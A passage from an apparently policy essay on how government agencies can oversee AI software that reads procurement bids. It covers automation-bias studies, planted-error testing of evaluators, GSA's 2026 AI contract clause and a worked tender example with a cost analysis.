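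In an older experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick describe in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), people in a simulated cockpit made fewer errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The third group in Austria also expected questions, so it is unclear why the results differ. Kupfer and colleagues point to research in which people did better when they were accountable for how they reached a decision rather than for how it turned out. Asking an evaluator to explain how she checked a rating may therefore work better than having her sign a statement that she is responsible for it.

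In another experiment published in 2000, Skitka's team found that two people monitoring the same automated system were just as likely as one person to miss its failures or follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss failures.

Recent studies with language models have not found a reliable remedy either. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three measures, including a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain passages, on 400 people answering logic questions or estimating quantities in pictures. The measures made people follow wrong advice less often but generally did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on this ability and counted seven positive effects of interventions,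 five negative effects and six cases with no clear effect. Only two of the experiments used people with expertise in the subject or in AI, so the results may not hold for procurement officials.

### What an agency can arrange

An evaluator with one hour for a 600-page bid has six seconds a page, and no screen design will make up for that. Before it fixes the award date, the agency can use the page count to decide how much reading time to allow. If it doesn't have enough readers, it can limit the length of bids.

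An agency can measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by planting some. Airports do this with software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. Planting errors also makes mistakes less rare, which helps because mistakes become rarer as software improves, and people are more likely to miss rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets that appeared in half the images, but 30% of those that appeared in only one image in 100. Kupfer and colleagues also cite studies in which people who had encountered a system's errors checked it more carefully afterwards.

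Suppose an agency plants 20 errors in software summaries of old bids and its evaluators find 14, or 70%. With so few errors, their real detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. If they also find seven of the software's own mistakes, the software probably made about ten and the evaluators missed about three. This estimate depends on the planted errors being as hard to find as the real ones, and a wrong date is much easier to spot than a missing clause.

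Planting false statements about bids in a live competition is risky, because one might remain in the final evaluation and give a losing bidder good grounds for a lawsuit. Agencies can use old tenders instead, though evaluators will be more careful if they know they are being tested. In high-volume work such as benefit claims, an agency can mix closed files with current ones, as long as it removes the closed files before anyone acts on the results.

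Second reviews catch other mistakes, but only if the agency samples the right cases. Suppose officials accept 950 of the software's 1,000 warnings in a year and override 50. Reviewing only the overrides will never reveal a warning that an official wrongly accepted. If a random sample of 100 accepted warnings contains five wrong ones, officials probably accepted about 48 wrong warnings over the year. Since pairs who watched the same system did no better than individuals, the second reviewer should start from the documents, without seeing the software's report or the first official's answer.

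A log should record the advice, the official's first judgement, the final decision, the reason and, where possible, the eventual outcome. The agency can then check whether enough of the overrides are right. But the log can discourage overrides, as the required justifications may have done in Polish job centres. An agency can avoid this by asking for an equally short reason, with a page number, whether the official agrees or disagrees. Managers should also investigate agreements as often as disagreements and not set a target for either.

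### What the vendor has to provide

An agency cannot keep such a log if the vendor controls the records and can change the model without telling anyone. GSA, the federal buying agency, released a draft of its standard contract clause for AI in March 2026, revised it in June, and issued a final version in September. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause came into force on 19 October and that formal rulemaking will follow. The clause covers GSA contracts for products in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data.

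The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given reviewers much of what they need. It required systems that retrieved documents to identify their sources, with direct links and relevant excerpts. It classed logs as government data, so the government would have owned them. It also required vendors to make a reasonable effort to let agencies try a major new version of a model for 30 days before the old one was withdrawn.

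Vendors objected that they could not deliver all this. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the software company Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control, and urged GSA to withdraw the June version. The chipmaker Nvidia said that developers who publish their models openly might never see government data and could not meet the clause's requirements. A coalition of contractors said its members could not force model developers to disclose as many of a system's intermediate steps as the clause required. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed some revisions but asked GSA to phase the clause in and reduce the cost of complying.

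These objections are reasonable where a contractor resells someone else's model, but they are weaker against links. The company that builds a bid-reading tool has the text of the bid and can attach page numbers to each finding without the model developer's help. A link doesn't show how the model reasoned, but an evaluator who only wants to check whether the bid contains a night-work plan doesn't need to know that.

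The final clause incorporates some of the vendors' points. It requires "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight. According to MeriTalk, the system must provide a summary of the steps it records, but not an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. An agency that wants every finding tied to a page of the bid should require this in its own order. Tillipman's conditions for using AI in evaluations would require such links.

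Logs need similar attention. The final clause excludes logs and metadata from its definition of the system's outputs, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The summary of recorded steps must still be available through an audit trail. But Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) says vendors must delete government data when the contract ends unless the contracting officer tells them otherwise. A losing bidder may sue months after an award, so the agency should export the original reports and instructions before the vendor deletes them.

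The notice periods are better. Vendors must give 30 days' written notice before they add or replace a model. The one gap is that when a developer decides to retire a model, the vendor has five business days from the developer's announcement to pass on the news. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* adds that agencies must be told within seven days about changes that make a model less accurate or truthful, and that they may test the model themselves and stop using it at any time. If a model changes during an evaluation, the agency should rerun all the bids through the new version so that it doesn't compare one system's findings on Bid A with another's on Bid B.

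### Who can use these rights?

A right to test a model is of little use to an agency whose staff don't know how to test it. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four large federal agencies and interviewed officials at a fifth. Officials at all five said they had limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. VA staff buying software to help with benefit decisions struggled to set the criteria for choosing a vendor. The 13 cases are not a representative sample, but GAO chose two of the agencies because their AI buying was relatively mature, so other agencies may well be worse off.

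The agencies also failed to write down what they had learned. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency found that a model for assessing disaster damage had trouble telling types of dwelling apart. They told the vendor but kept no record for their colleagues, and the agency later kept the vendor for another year. The VA dropped a suicide prevention tool that did not justify its cost and documented no lessons, although it was buying other tools for the same purpose. GAO recommended that the four agencies collect such lessons systematically, and all agreed.

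A second report, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), looked at AI in small-business contracting. Its expert panel said that human review can reduce some of the risks and that a shortage of technical staff is a barrier to using AI. Small agencies could share a team that tests the common tools, plants the errors and publishes the results. GSA already does its own testing of leading models for a platform that many agencies use. But a shared team could not judge a flood plan, so each agency would still need its own engineers.

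### One tender from start to finish

The bypass contract is an example of how the measures could be combined. Suppose the agency follows the American approach, in which scores help the deciding official but don't bind her. Each of the two bids is 600 pages long. The software may list possible problems and link to the page where each appears, but it may not score or rank the bids.

| Stage | Who acts | What they can see | What they record |
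|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bids arrive | Deciding official | Results of a rehearsal on an old tender with planted errors | The criteria, the weights and the software's permitted tasks |
| Days 1–5 | Two evaluators, working separately | Both technical bids in full, without prices or software findings | Scores and reasons, with page numbers |
| Day 6 | The same evaluators, still separately | The software's findings | Agreement or disagreement with each finding, and any change to a score |
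| Day 7 | Evaluators and a moderator | Both sets of scores and the log of changes | Agreed scores and reasons |
| Days 8–9 | Second reviewer | The chapters on flooding and staffing only | An independent view of each |
| Day 10 | Deciding official | The bids, prices, board's report, second review and log | Her choice and her reasons |

In the rehearsal, the evaluators caught seven of ten planted errors. The three they missed were omissions in the section on flooding, so the deciding official tells them not to rely on a summary for that section.

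After five days of reading, at about two minutes a page, both evaluators give Bid A 78 for quality and Bid B 85, and B leads by 87.36 to 86.80. On day 6 the software reports that page 412 of B's bid lets the builder raise its price after a flood, which both evaluators had missed. They open the page, find the clause and cut B's quality score to 84. The software also reports that A has no plan for night work. One evaluator remembers the plan from her reading, and the other finds it on page 230, so both reject the finding.

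A now leads 86.80 to 86.76. B would have won if the evaluators had ignored the software, or if they had accepted both findings and taken a point from A as well (86.76 to 86.20). They reached a different result because they could check each finding quickly and had already read enough to know what to look for.

A lead of 0.04 of a point is very little evidence that one bid is better, so the agency requires a second review whenever the gap is under one point. The second reviewer, who has not seen the software's report, agrees that B has the better flood plan and notices the same price clause. The deciding official reads the relevant pages of both bids. She decides that B's plan is not worth an extra $4 million if the town must pay much of the cost of a flood anyway, and awards the contract to A.

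The agency keeps the software's original report, the model version and every change to the scores. When B's builder asks why it lost, the official can point to page 412 and give her own reason. If the builder suspects that the software invented a weakness, a court can compare the report with the bid and see how each evaluator dealt with the alleged weakness.

### When the procedure costs too much

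The extra checks in this example might take 60 hours:

- 16 for the rehearsal
- 8 for checking the findings
- 12 for the second review
- 20 for running the software and saving its output
- 4 for the deciding official

Sixty hours of work at $100 an hour costs $6,000, which is negligible for a $40 million road but 30% of the price of a $20,000 order of office chairs.

Suppose the checks reduce the chance of choosing the wrong bid by one percentage point, and a wrong choice wastes 10% of the contract's value. The checks would then save 0.1% of the value on average, which covers their cost on contracts above $6 million. If the agency would otherwise have relied on summaries, it should also count the evaluators' 80 hours of reading as a cost, which raises the threshold to $14 million. Both thresholds depend on guesses that an agency could replace with data by measuring its error rates.

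For small purchases, an agency can check a sample afterwards. An office that places 2,000 routine orders a year could review 40 chosen at random in 20 hours, at half an hour each. If it found a pattern of mistakes, it could correct the rule or the software for all later orders. The agency would then keep, on simple orders, most of the savings that Carril found when American agencies dropped their stricter procedures. It should not extend this exception to software that decides whose benefits to stop, even if the software is cheap.
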